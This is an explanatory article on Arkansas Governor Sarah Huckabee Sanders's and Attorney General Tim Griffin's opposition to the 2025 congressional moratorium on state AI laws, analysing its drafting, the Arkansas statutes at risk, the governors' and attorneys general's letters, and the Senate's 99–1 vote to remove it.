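# Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Arkansas's opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws

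## The ten-year moratorium and the Arkansas laws at stake

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a Republican who served as White House press secretary in President Trump's first term, became governor of Arkansas in January 2023. Tim Griffin, a Republican and former congressman, became the state's attorney general the same month. In 2025 both opposed a proposed moratorium in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. The moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's legislative program. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* reported that Sanders and sixteen other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium while supporting the rest of the bill. Governors rarely oppose their own party over a bill of that kind, but many Republican-run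 states had AI laws that they would have been unable to enforce. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

### Preemption by way of a budget bill

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress can preempt, or displace, state law. Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes with a federal one, but the moratorium contained none. The closest precedents Weil (2025) identifies in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* were much narrower: a law against state taxes on internet access, and the 1978 act that ended state control of airline fares, routes and services.

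Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because it could pass the Senate with fewer votes. Most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation, a procedure dating from 1974, lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision in such a bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must be more than "merely incidental" to the policy. A provision with no such effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has it. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether provisions comply, and setting aside an adverse ruling takes 60 votes.

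The bar is fairly high. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised against a minimum-wage increase that would have had a large effect on the federal budget, reasoning that it was really labor policy. Weil argued that a ban on state AI laws had a far weaker link to the budget. The Senate's redrafting over the following weeks makes most sense as an attempt to create a stronger one.

### From a flat ban to a condition on money

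The House passed its version on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the measure, reproduces the wording. Legislatures could still pass AI laws, but for ten years no state or locality could "enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". "Automated decision system" was the broadest of the three terms, covering any process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". An insurer's pricing formula might fit that definition as well as a chatbot would.

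The House text had two exceptions. One covered laws whose main purpose and effect was to clear the way for AI, for instance by speeding up permits. The other, which House Republicans added shortly before the vote, covered any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty", according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

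Supporters claimed that the moratorium also exempted generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, which bind everyone whatever technology they use. The text does include that phrase, but only as part of one of several conditions, all of which a law had to meet. The law had to promote AI, put no substantive requirement on AI unless a general law put the same one on comparable systems, and charge only reasonable fees. A fraud statute does not exist to promote AI, so it would fail the first condition. Weil also found no support in the text for the supporters' claim. A state could still have argued that a fraud statute does not regulate AI at all, and a court might well have agreed.

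On 5 June, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version that left the ban's wording almost unchanged but made compliance a condition of funding under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states $42.45 billion to extend internet access. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) quotes the text, under which "no amounts made available to carry out this section" could go to a state that broke the moratorium. Cruz's draft also added $500 million to the program and opened it to AI infrastructure. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) attributes the switch to a funding condition to the Byrd Rule, which the House's blanket ban would probably have failed.

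The new draft also changed the exceptions, which mattered more for Arkansas than the broadband money. It removed the exception for criminal penalties. It added a mention of "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", but still joined the conditions with "and", so a law still had to meet all of them to be exempt.

The parliamentarian cleared the provision on 21 June, then reopened the question amid a dispute over how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. A 25 June rewrite renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" but still attached it to funds under "this section". The Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that this section was the statute behind the entire program. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an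 example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had a $317 million allocation but had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. On Cantwell's reading, it could not have done so without first certifying that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws, even if it never sought any of the new $500 million.

On 27 June the parliamentarian ruled that the provision could stay "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to the Senate Democrats' announcement quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The ruling shrank the penalty to about 1.2% of the program's size, but a participating state would still have to stop enforcing the same laws.

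Two days later, Cruz agreed on the last version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where the ELVIS Act protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the moratorium from ten years to five. It also replaced the "and" with "or", which gave generally applicable laws a separate exception. As examples it listed laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". It did not restore the criminal-penalty exception.

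A law qualified for the new exception only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that this qualifier applies to the whole list, and that a law such as the ELVIS Act, which burdens AI companies almost exclusively, would probably fail it. They also expected that a company facing enforcement could sue the state, so even a law that deserved the exception might have to be defended in court. The R Street Institute, which supported the deal, argued in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the new words only clarified an existing exemption. That reading is hard to reconcile with the "and" in the House text and in the Senate's text of 5 June.

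The five-year version was somewhat less voluntary than its sponsors said. A state that refused the new money took on no obligations. But if a state accepted some and then enforced a forbidden law, the Commerce Department could "deobligate grant funds", and the text does not limit that power to the new grants. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the department could use it to threaten a state's whole share of the $42.45 billion.

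### The case for one rulebook

The sponsors had a serious argument. A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, so if California or Colorado dictates how to build or document that model, the developer will often find it easier to comply nationwide than to maintain a separate version for each state. The strictest legislature then makes policy for people who never voted for it. Cruz's one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, argues that no single state should be able to write the AI rules for the whole country. On this view, preemption protects Arkansans from California's rules, an argument a Republican governor might be expected to like.

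"You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told Fortune (2025). He argued that AI operates across state borders and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government, but he was unsure whether the House's ban could get through Senate procedure.

The volume of state legislation made the case for a moratorium more urgent. State legislatures considered 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, and members had introduced about 1,000 more by June 2025, according to Reason's *The Senate Is One Step Closer To Passing a 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Small companies often can't pay lawyers to track these bills as large ones can, which is why a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a letter quoted by CFO Dive, said a patchwork would "hit hardest on small businesses". Cruz's summary also argued that whichever country leads in AI will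 shape the century, and that rules that slow American companies help China.

The sponsors also answered the charge that they were leaving people unprotected. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, states would keep their technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection and intellectual property. A state could still prosecute someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, for example.

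The argument for a single national rulebook is strongest against laws that tell developers how to design, test or document a model, because one state's choice affects the others. It is much weaker against a law that punishes a person in Little Rock for circulating a fake nude photograph. A count of "AI-related" bills includes both kinds. The China argument depends on how much state laws slow American companies, and Cruz's summary gives no estimate of that. The moratorium also would not have created federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked.

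### What Arkansas had enacted

Arkansas's laws dealt mostly with local matters. In its 2025 session, the state legislature passed five acts on AI, and Sanders signed them.

Act 927, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1876* (2025), sets out who owns AI-generated content and trained models. A person who gives a generative AI tool its input owns the resulting content, provided the content infringes no existing rights. A person who supplies the data to train a model owns the trained model, if that person acquired the data lawfully and has not signed the rights away. Employers own what employees make with AI at the employer's direction as part of the job. The act sets no penalty and creates no agency. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that it also provides no specific remedies, so owners have to rely on ordinary property claims. A moratorium on *enforcement* would therefore have had very little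 to stop. A dispute could arise if an AI company's terms of service claimed the output for the company, since the act mentions contracts only in connection with trained models.

Act 159, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1071* (2025), amends the state's 2016 publicity-rights law to protect people whose "photograph, voice, or likeness" someone reproduces with AI and uses commercially. Victims can seek injunctions and damages, according to Recording Law's *Arkansas AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Because these remedies are civil, the House's criminal exception would not have applied. The amendment also names AI expressly, which is why Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* listed laws of this type among those the moratorium might preempt.

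Two criminal laws cover sexual images. Act 827 makes it an offense to distribute a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. According to Recording Law, a first offense is a misdemeanor with up to a year in jail, and later offenses are felonies. Act 977 extends the law on child sexual abuse material to images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real child. The Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) covers any such image, "including without limitation" computer-generated ones, but excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It also exempts online services that produce such material in good-faith safety testing of AI systems.

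Act 848 requires public bodies to adopt policies on their use of AI and automated decision tools, train their staff, and leave the final decision to a human employee, according to Recording Law's summary. The House passed it 93–0 and the Senate 35–0. Cantwell's analysis says the moratorium would have let states govern AI they develop themselves but not the commercial AI they buy. Arkansas agencies presumably buy most of the AI they use. The counterargument is that a state instructing its own employees is managing an office, not regulating interstate commerce.

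The table gives the most likely result for each act. In the two Senate columns, "blocked" means the act would be blocked only if Arkansas came under the funding condition.

| Arkansas law | House text, ten years | Senate texts, ten years | Blackburn–Cruz text, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 927: ownership of AI output and models | Probably not blocked; little to enforce | Probably not blocked | Probably not blocked |
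| Act 159: commercial use of likeness | Probably blocked for AI copies | Probably blocked, unless it counts as a general law | Uncertain: likeness is listed, but the burden test applies |
| Act 827: sexual deepfakes | Not blocked: criminal penalty | At risk: no criminal exception | At risk: adult images are not listed |
| Act 977: AI images of child sexual abuse | Not blocked: criminal penalty | Probably not blocked, but without express protection | Probably not blocked: listed, but the burden test applies |
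| Act 848: government use of AI | Probably blocked for purchased AI | Probably blocked for purchased AI | Probably blocked for purchased AI |

Most of these acts were safe under every version of the moratorium if a law "regulates" AI systems only when it gives orders to the people who build or sell them, but most were at risk if attaching consequences to the use of AI also counts. The House's exception for criminal laws suggests that its drafters took the broader reading seriously, since the exception would have protected little under the narrow one. If the broader reading was plausible, a state attorney general would have had good reason to worry that the Senate texts dropped the exception.

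Some of the warnings went too far, though. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell's staff listed an Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls, in force since 1981, among the laws in danger. A machine that dials numbers and plays a recording does not obviously issue a score, classification or recommendation, so a court would have had to stretch the definition considerably to cover it.

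The moratorium would have restricted future Arkansas laws more than existing ones. Senate Bill 258, a broad privacy bill, would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the kind of requirement the moratorium's sponsors most wanted to prevent. The bill died in the Arkansas Senate when the session ended on 5 May 2025. Under the House text, a later legislature could have passed it, but the state could not have enforced its AI provisions until 2035.

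## The letter of seventeen Republican governors and its arguments

In a Washington Post op-ed of 26 June 2025, *America Can't Wait 10 Years to Regulate AI*, Sanders urged Congress to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. The next day, with the Senate still rewriting the provision, she and sixteen other governors made the same request in the Republican governors' letter (2025) to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Several passages of the letter match the op-ed almost word for word.

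Seventeen of the country's 27 Republican governors signed the letter. Besides Sanders, the signers were Kay Ivey (Alabama), Mike Dunleavy (Alaska), Brian Kemp (Georgia), Brad Little (Idaho), Kim Reynolds (Iowa), Jeff Landry (Louisiana), Mike Kehoe (Missouri), Greg Gianforte (Montana), Jim Pillen (Nebraska), Kelly Armstrong (North Dakota), Kevin Stitt (Oklahoma), Henry McMaster (South Carolina), Larry Rhoden (South Dakota), Bill Lee (Tennessee), Spencer Cox (Utah) and Mark Gordon (Wyoming). Thune is from South Dakota and Johnson is from Louisiana, so each received the request from his own state's governor.

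Greg Abbott of Texas and Ron DeSantis of Florida, who govern the two largest Republican-led states, did not sign the letter, nor did Glenn Youngkin of Virginia or Mike DeWine of Ohio. Not signing is weak evidence that a governor supported the moratorium. DeSantis criticized it separately at a press conference, as Green reported in *DeSantis opposes proposed AI restrictions in new Senate bill*. On 22 June, Abbott had just signed a state law that bans AI models that intentionally discriminate or encourage self-harm or crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025).

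### The practical arguments

The governors mainly objected that Congress would disable laws that already protected people. They wrote that states had "led on smart regulations of the AI industry" and gave examples from Arkansas and Utah. The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*, the press release that accompanied the letter, lists the Arkansas laws as Acts 927, 159 and 977. Act 927 is a weaker example because it deals with the ownership of AI output and contains almost nothing for Congress to disable.

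Utah's law is a much better example. It requires some businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI, and it creates civil liability for AI-related violations of consumer law. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), an analysis for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, rated the law likely to be preempted under both the House and Senate texts. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) listed chatbot disclosure rules among the laws the moratorium would almost certainly block. The sponsors' assurance that technology-neutral laws would survive does not cover Utah's law, which was written specifically for AI.

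The Republican governors wrote that in exchange for these laws, people would get "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". Neither chamber's text contained any such regulations. Supporters answered that a pause would help Congress write them. According to IAPP, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a House hearing that states grow attached to their own frameworks and then obstruct a national one, as he said had happened with privacy law. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, made a similar case in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Obernolte may be right about privacy, but the moratorium set Congress no deadline. Companies would have been free of state AI rules even if federal rules never followed, and would have had less reason to ask for federal ones.

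Sanders predicted in the op-ed, though not in the letter, that Congress would be "paralyzed by industry lobbying and fail to act", and pointed to its slowness in protecting children on social media. The evidence for this is mixed, because Congress could evidently act on at least one narrow problem she cared about. About five weeks earlier, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

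Sanders had more support on broader rules. According to Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025), OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models, despite endorsing government oversight in congressional hearings. But California's governor vetoed the bill, so companies can evidently lobby states too. The better argument for the states is that a company that stops a bill in one of them still has to deal with the other forty-nine.

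The complaint about procedure appears only in the letter, where the governors accused Congress of "burying" the provision "without a thoughtful public debate". There had been some debate. On 14 May the House Energy and Commerce Committee rejected an amendment by Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, to remove the moratorium, as DLA Piper (2025) reported. One of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May, but that was a week after the committee had voted and a day before the full House did. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried and failed to have the Rules Committee strike the provision. The House never held a separate floor vote on the moratorium, so a Republican who disliked it had to weigh it against the whole of Trump's tax program.

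The governors shared the sponsors' goal of beating China in AI. They called AI "the next front in industrial competition" but wrote that America should not "sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win. Sanders could argue this without looking soft on China because Arkansas was the first state to force a Chinese-affiliated company off its farmland.

Supporters of the moratorium replied that America's rivals would not tolerate such a patchwork. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said at the House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. Macarena Martinez, Cruz's communications director, asked whether senators wanted their constituents "subjected to the laws and mandates of California and Colorado", as Adams (2025) reported in *Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire*.

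Sanders and the other governors had no answer to Martinez's question and mentioned neither state. The principle they defended protects Colorado's rules for developers as much as Arkansas's criminal code. Their best reply would have been that the Senate's moratorium would have done little to restrain California anyway. Adams noted that California, with an annual budget of about $327 billion, could afford to give up its $1.9 billion in federal broadband money and keep its AI laws.

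### The claim about child pornography

The most alarming claim in the op-ed was that the moratorium would leave Arkansas and other states "unable to ban AI child pornography for a full decade". Adams (2025) reported in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill* that Sanders made the same point in an interview with The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Arkansas had already banned the material through Act 977 and the moratorium restricted enforcing laws, not passing them. A fairer reading is that Arkansas could not have enforced its ban.

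Even on that reading, the claim is wrong under the House text. House Republicans had exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, and a committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes were important for enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Act 977 relies on criminal offenses, so the exemption would have covered it.

Sanders has a better case under the Senate text, because Cruz had dropped the criminal exemption. Martinez dismissed the worry as "fearmongering" and said the provision did not prohibit any "generally applicable law" on child sexual abuse material. Her assurance is weakened by how narrowly the Senate had drafted the exemption for such laws.

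But Arkansas may not have needed an exemption. Act 977 punishes people who make, trade or possess the images it covers, including AI images, so a prosecutor could say with some confidence that it is a law about images, not AI systems. MultiState listed child sexual abuse laws among those that would probably survive. Some risk remained because "regulating" has no settled legal meaning, as the moratorium's supporters acknowledged in the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. A defendant could also have pointed out that the act's definition of "computer generated" mentions AI.

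Laws aimed at the software were more at risk. MultiState expected the moratorium to block state laws restricting access to AI systems that create sexual deepfakes. If so, Arkansas could have kept jailing people for the images but could not have enforced a new law against the apps that produce them. That would have been a serious loss, and Sanders could have said so without exaggerating.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material would have stayed illegal under the moratorium, because the PROTECT Act, a federal law of 2003, covers computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from a real child. The Senate's version of the moratorium applied only to states that took the broadband money. Sanders and the other governors described it as a flat ban, which was true of the House text, and did not mention broadband. Tennessee's attorney general, who also opposed the moratorium, chose examples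 more carefully in a post on 26 June, naming the ELVIS Act and the state's data privacy law as the Tennessee laws most at risk.

The governors left the "full decade" claim out of their letter but still listed the ban on sexually explicit AI images, "especially children", among the protections that the moratorium would stop. PolitiFact found that many pending state bills aimed to criminalize AI-generated child pornography.

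### Federalism as a political argument

The governors called the moratorium "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned". This is a selective account of history, because the founders also wrote the Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, which requires state judges to follow valid federal laws over conflicting state ones. They had watched the first national government struggle under the Articles of Confederation because it could not make the states comply. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, which clearly includes selling AI services nationwide.

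Sanders and the other governors made a political argument, asking Congress not to use its power to impose the moratorium. They did not claim that the moratorium was unconstitutional, and they cited no clause or case. They supported their request with a familiar phrase: "Let states function as the laboratories of democracy they were intended to be." Republican state legislators used the same image at a press conference on 26 June, where Dan Knodl of Wisconsin warned Congress against putting "handcuffs on the laboratories", according to Pluribus News.

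The idea that states can serve as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to sell ice and could refuse one where existing sellers met the need. The Supreme Court struck down the law as an unreasonable restriction on ordinary business. Brandeis thought judges should let Oklahoma try the law, since a state can "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country".

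Brandeis's dissent supports the governors less than they implied. He was asking courts to defer to states, and said nothing to limit Congress. He also called state experimentation one of the "happy incidents" of the federal system, which suggests a lucky by-product more than something the founders intended. And he assumed that an experiment would not put the rest of the country at risk. Arkansas's law on AI copies of a person's likeness meets that condition fairly well, because people in other states lose little if it fails. A state rule on how to build or test a model may not meet it, as the sponsors argued about California.

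State experiments are also useful only if someone learns from them, and Texas offers a modest example. According to Bloomberg Government, a Texas legislator abandoned a bill modeled on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which fellow Republicans found too restrictive, and the state enacted a different measure. Colorado's law had not yet taken effect, so Texas was reacting to its wording, not its results. Hung (2026) argued in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium would have cut off such experiments.

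Some supporters of the moratorium also valued the states' experiments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes the National Retail Federation as saying that there was "much to learn" from states with AI laws. But the federation wanted to pause enforcement while Congress set national standards. That seems self-defeating, because Congress can learn very little from a law that nobody enforces.

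### Whether Congress can ban state laws and replace them with nothing

Other opponents did make a constitutional argument. Congress can override state law by regulating people and companies, but it cannot give orders to state governments, which courts call commandeering. The leading case is *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). A 1992 federal law forbade states to authorize sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal offense. New Jersey repealed some of its bans anyway, and the sports leagues sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for New Jersey, holding that Congress had given the states an order. The Center for the Study of Federalism says the decision slightly narrowed Congress's power by requiring preemption laws to regulate private actors.

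Just Security considered the moratorium an easy case under *Murphy* because the House text addressed only the states, not the conduct of companies, and no federal framework governed AI in private markets. If every ban on state action counted as a right for the companies that benefit, there would be no distinction between preemption and commandeering. Hung also objected that the House text would have displaced state AI laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal law. An article in Tech Policy Press questioned whether even an older, narrow ban on state internet taxes would clearly be lawful after *Murphy*.

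Riggs, then a Yale law student, reached the opposite conclusion in *Moratoria After Murphy*, while calling broad preemption without federal standards a bad idea. Riggs relied on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. That act also specifies what states "may not enact or enforce", and the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes it as express preemption. The justices in *Murphy* still approved of it because, whatever its wording, it in substance gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. On Riggs's account, a moratorium would likewise give people and companies a right not to be subject to state AI laws, and such a right, like freedom of speech, needs no regulatory program behind it.

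Riggs has the stronger argument. The gambling law required states to keep an activity illegal, so it freed nobody. The moratorium would have freed AI companies from state rules, much as the 1978 act freed airlines, and a court could describe that freedom as a private right without much difficulty. The airline comparison is imperfect because AI had no comparable federal system to deregulate. In a later case, reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court explained that Congress blocked state airline laws so that states would not undo federal deregulation. A court might distinguish the moratorium on that basis, but Riggs found no Supreme Court decision that had struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal scheme.

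The commandeering objection looks strongest for laws like Arkansas's Act 848, which governs how public employees use AI. Stopping a state from enforcing rules on its own staff does not seem to protect any private right. A court might have avoided the problem by reading the moratorium narrowly. MultiState thought laws on government use of AI would probably survive, and Haykel thought the same of two of the three examples in that category. Cantwell, however, expected the moratorium to block rules on AI that states buy.

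By the time the governors wrote, the Senate had largely avoided the *Murphy* problem by turning the ban into a condition on a grant. A state can refuse a grant, and Congress may attach conditions as long as they are not coercive. The condition became harder to challenge as coercive on the day of the letter, when the parliamentarian limited it to the new $500 million.

### What the governors wanted from Congress

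The governors objected to preemption without a replacement, not to federal AI rules as such. They described the state laws as "commonsense changes that every state, and Congress, should get behind", in effect inviting Congress to adopt similar protections. They left open whether they would accept a federal law that displaced their own. Their complaint about regulations that had not yet been written suggests that written ones might satisfy them. But they also refused to support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens", and a strict federal law could do that too.

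The governors were careful not to blame Trump for the moratorium. They opened by praising the bill's tax cuts, welfare changes and border measures, called the moratorium "one small portion" that Congress had added, and endorsed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance". The Republican Governors Association published the letter under a headline that put the praise for the bill first. Attributing the moratorium to Congress was generous to the White House, since IAPP saw the measure's survival in the House as one of the stronger signs of the administration's own approach to AI.

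Sanders asked senators to join Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, in opposing the provision, and noted that Hawley had promised to force a floor vote on it. A Republican senator could do this and still vote for Trump's bill. The governors made no threat, whereas Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had said that she would vote against any bill that contained the moratorium.

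## The attorneys general's letter and the Senate's 99–1 vote

On 16 May 2025, Griffin and 39 other attorneys general sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the moratorium. This was six weeks before the governors wrote and six days before the House passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it. The attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Vermont led the effort, and Griffin and 35 others joined them, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025).

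The letter's four leaders were Democrats Phil Weiser of Colorado and Charity Clark of Vermont and Republicans Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and John Formella of New Hampshire. All 22 Democratic state attorneys general and 15 of the 28 Republicans signed. The remaining three signers represented the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Arkansas was one of eight states where the attorney general signed this letter and the governor signed the one in June.

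### What an attorney general enforces

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer, whose duties include defending state laws in court and, in most states, suing companies that violate consumer protection, privacy or competition rules. Local prosecutors bring most criminal cases in Arkansas, so Griffin's office matters most in civil cases, such as those under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Because the moratorium targeted enforcement, it would have restricted officials like Griffin more than it restricted legislators.

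The attorneys general objected that the bill offered no "regulatory scheme to replace or supplement" the state laws, according to StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. They cited data privacy and social media as areas where states had acted while Congress had not. They also wrote that the state laws followed years of consultation with consumers, industry and advocates, and that AI would raise further problems, many "unforeseeable today".

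That last argument is strong against a ten-year ban, because a state that discovered a new harm in 2027 could not have enforced a law against it until 2035. The claim about careful consultation is weaker. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the moratorium, conceded that many state AI proposals "struggle to find the right balance".

Skrmetti predicted that without state oversight Americans would suffer repeated violations of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, interpreted the House text more narrowly, saying the ban did not seem intended to affect laws that treat AI and other systems alike. Most antitrust and consumer-protection law is of that kind, so Skrmetti probably overstated the threat to it, although the loosely drafted exemptions left some doubt.

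More than 140 civil-rights and consumer groups made Skrmetti's point better in their own letter, which StateScoop also quoted. An attorney general who suspects that an algorithm discriminates has to find out how it works, and a state transparency rule can require the company to disclose that. Without such rules, a general law against discrimination might survive the moratorium but be very hard to enforce.

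The governors later made the same main complaint, but they wrote as Republicans to Republican leaders, while the attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties. The coalition of attorneys general also included California and Colorado, the two states whose AI rules the moratorium's supporters complained about most. Weiser would have preferred Congress to lead. "In an ideal world, Congress would be driving the conversation forward," he said in the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser co-leads 40 bipartisan AGs urging Congress* (2025).

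### Hawley, Blackburn and the votes Cruz needed

Once the Senate's draft bill included the moratorium, opponents needed a majority to remove it. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on 27 June that most of the 47 Democrats were ready to vote for removal. If all 47 did, they would need four of the 53 Republicans to join them.

Hawley was the first prominent Republican senator to promise to fight the moratorium. After the House sent the bill to the Senate, he said, "I'll try to do everything I can to kill that," in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*. By 6 June he was planning an amendment to remove it, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025).

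Blackburn also objected early, but she was more open to a deal than Hawley, who wanted the provision removed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* recounts that on 18 June she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee at an online roundtable on the moratorium. Tennessee's attorney general, Skrmetti, had co-led the May letter, so Blackburn was hearing the attorneys general's case from him nine days before the governors wrote. On 24 June she told Axios that she was willing to work with Cruz so that states could protect their citizens "until we have a national standard". Cruz could offer her the protection she wanted for laws like Tennessee's.

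Rand Paul of Kentucky told the Texas Tribune on 26 June that he would support an amendment to remove the moratorium. News From The States reported that Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were also expected to oppose it. With Hawley and Blackburn, that made five Republicans, one more than the opponents needed if every Democrat joined them. It is not clear when Moran and Johnson decided, but Cruz was at least close to losing before the governors sent their letter on 27 June.

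### A compromise that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on the five-year version, which exempted general laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The deal also set aside $25 million of the new $500 million for the Commerce Department to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure.

Cruz said Trump called the deal "a terrific agreement", but on Monday many opponents of the moratorium criticized its burden test. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* quotes a coalition of over 130 organizations as arguing that many recent state laws burden AI systems "by design", because legislators wrote them to address problems AI had created. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the deal did not protect even the ELVIS Act, the Tennessee law Blackburn cared about most.

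According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell warned that companies could also use the burden test against pending lawsuits, including one in which dozens of state attorneys general allege that Meta designed its platforms to addict teenagers. She and the coalition said that states would have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome, but the amendment does not say who would have to prove this.

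Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night. She said in a statement that its wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She would accept preemption if Congress first passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law. That same night she joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole provision.

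### Ninety-nine to one

The Senate reached the amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night series of votes on the budget bill. Cruz told colleagues that the compromise "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out (Congressional Record, 2025). He blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical leftwing groups", among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

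Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He acknowledged that many senators "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would not have recorded how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. It began at 4:09 a.m. and ended fifteen minutes later, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025). Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only no vote.

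The 99–1 vote greatly overstates how far senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, as did Moreno, who had warned against a 50-state patchwork of laws. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support and Cruz had given up, voting to keep the provision could achieve nothing, and it would have put a senator on record against child-safety groups and much of the Republican Party in the states.

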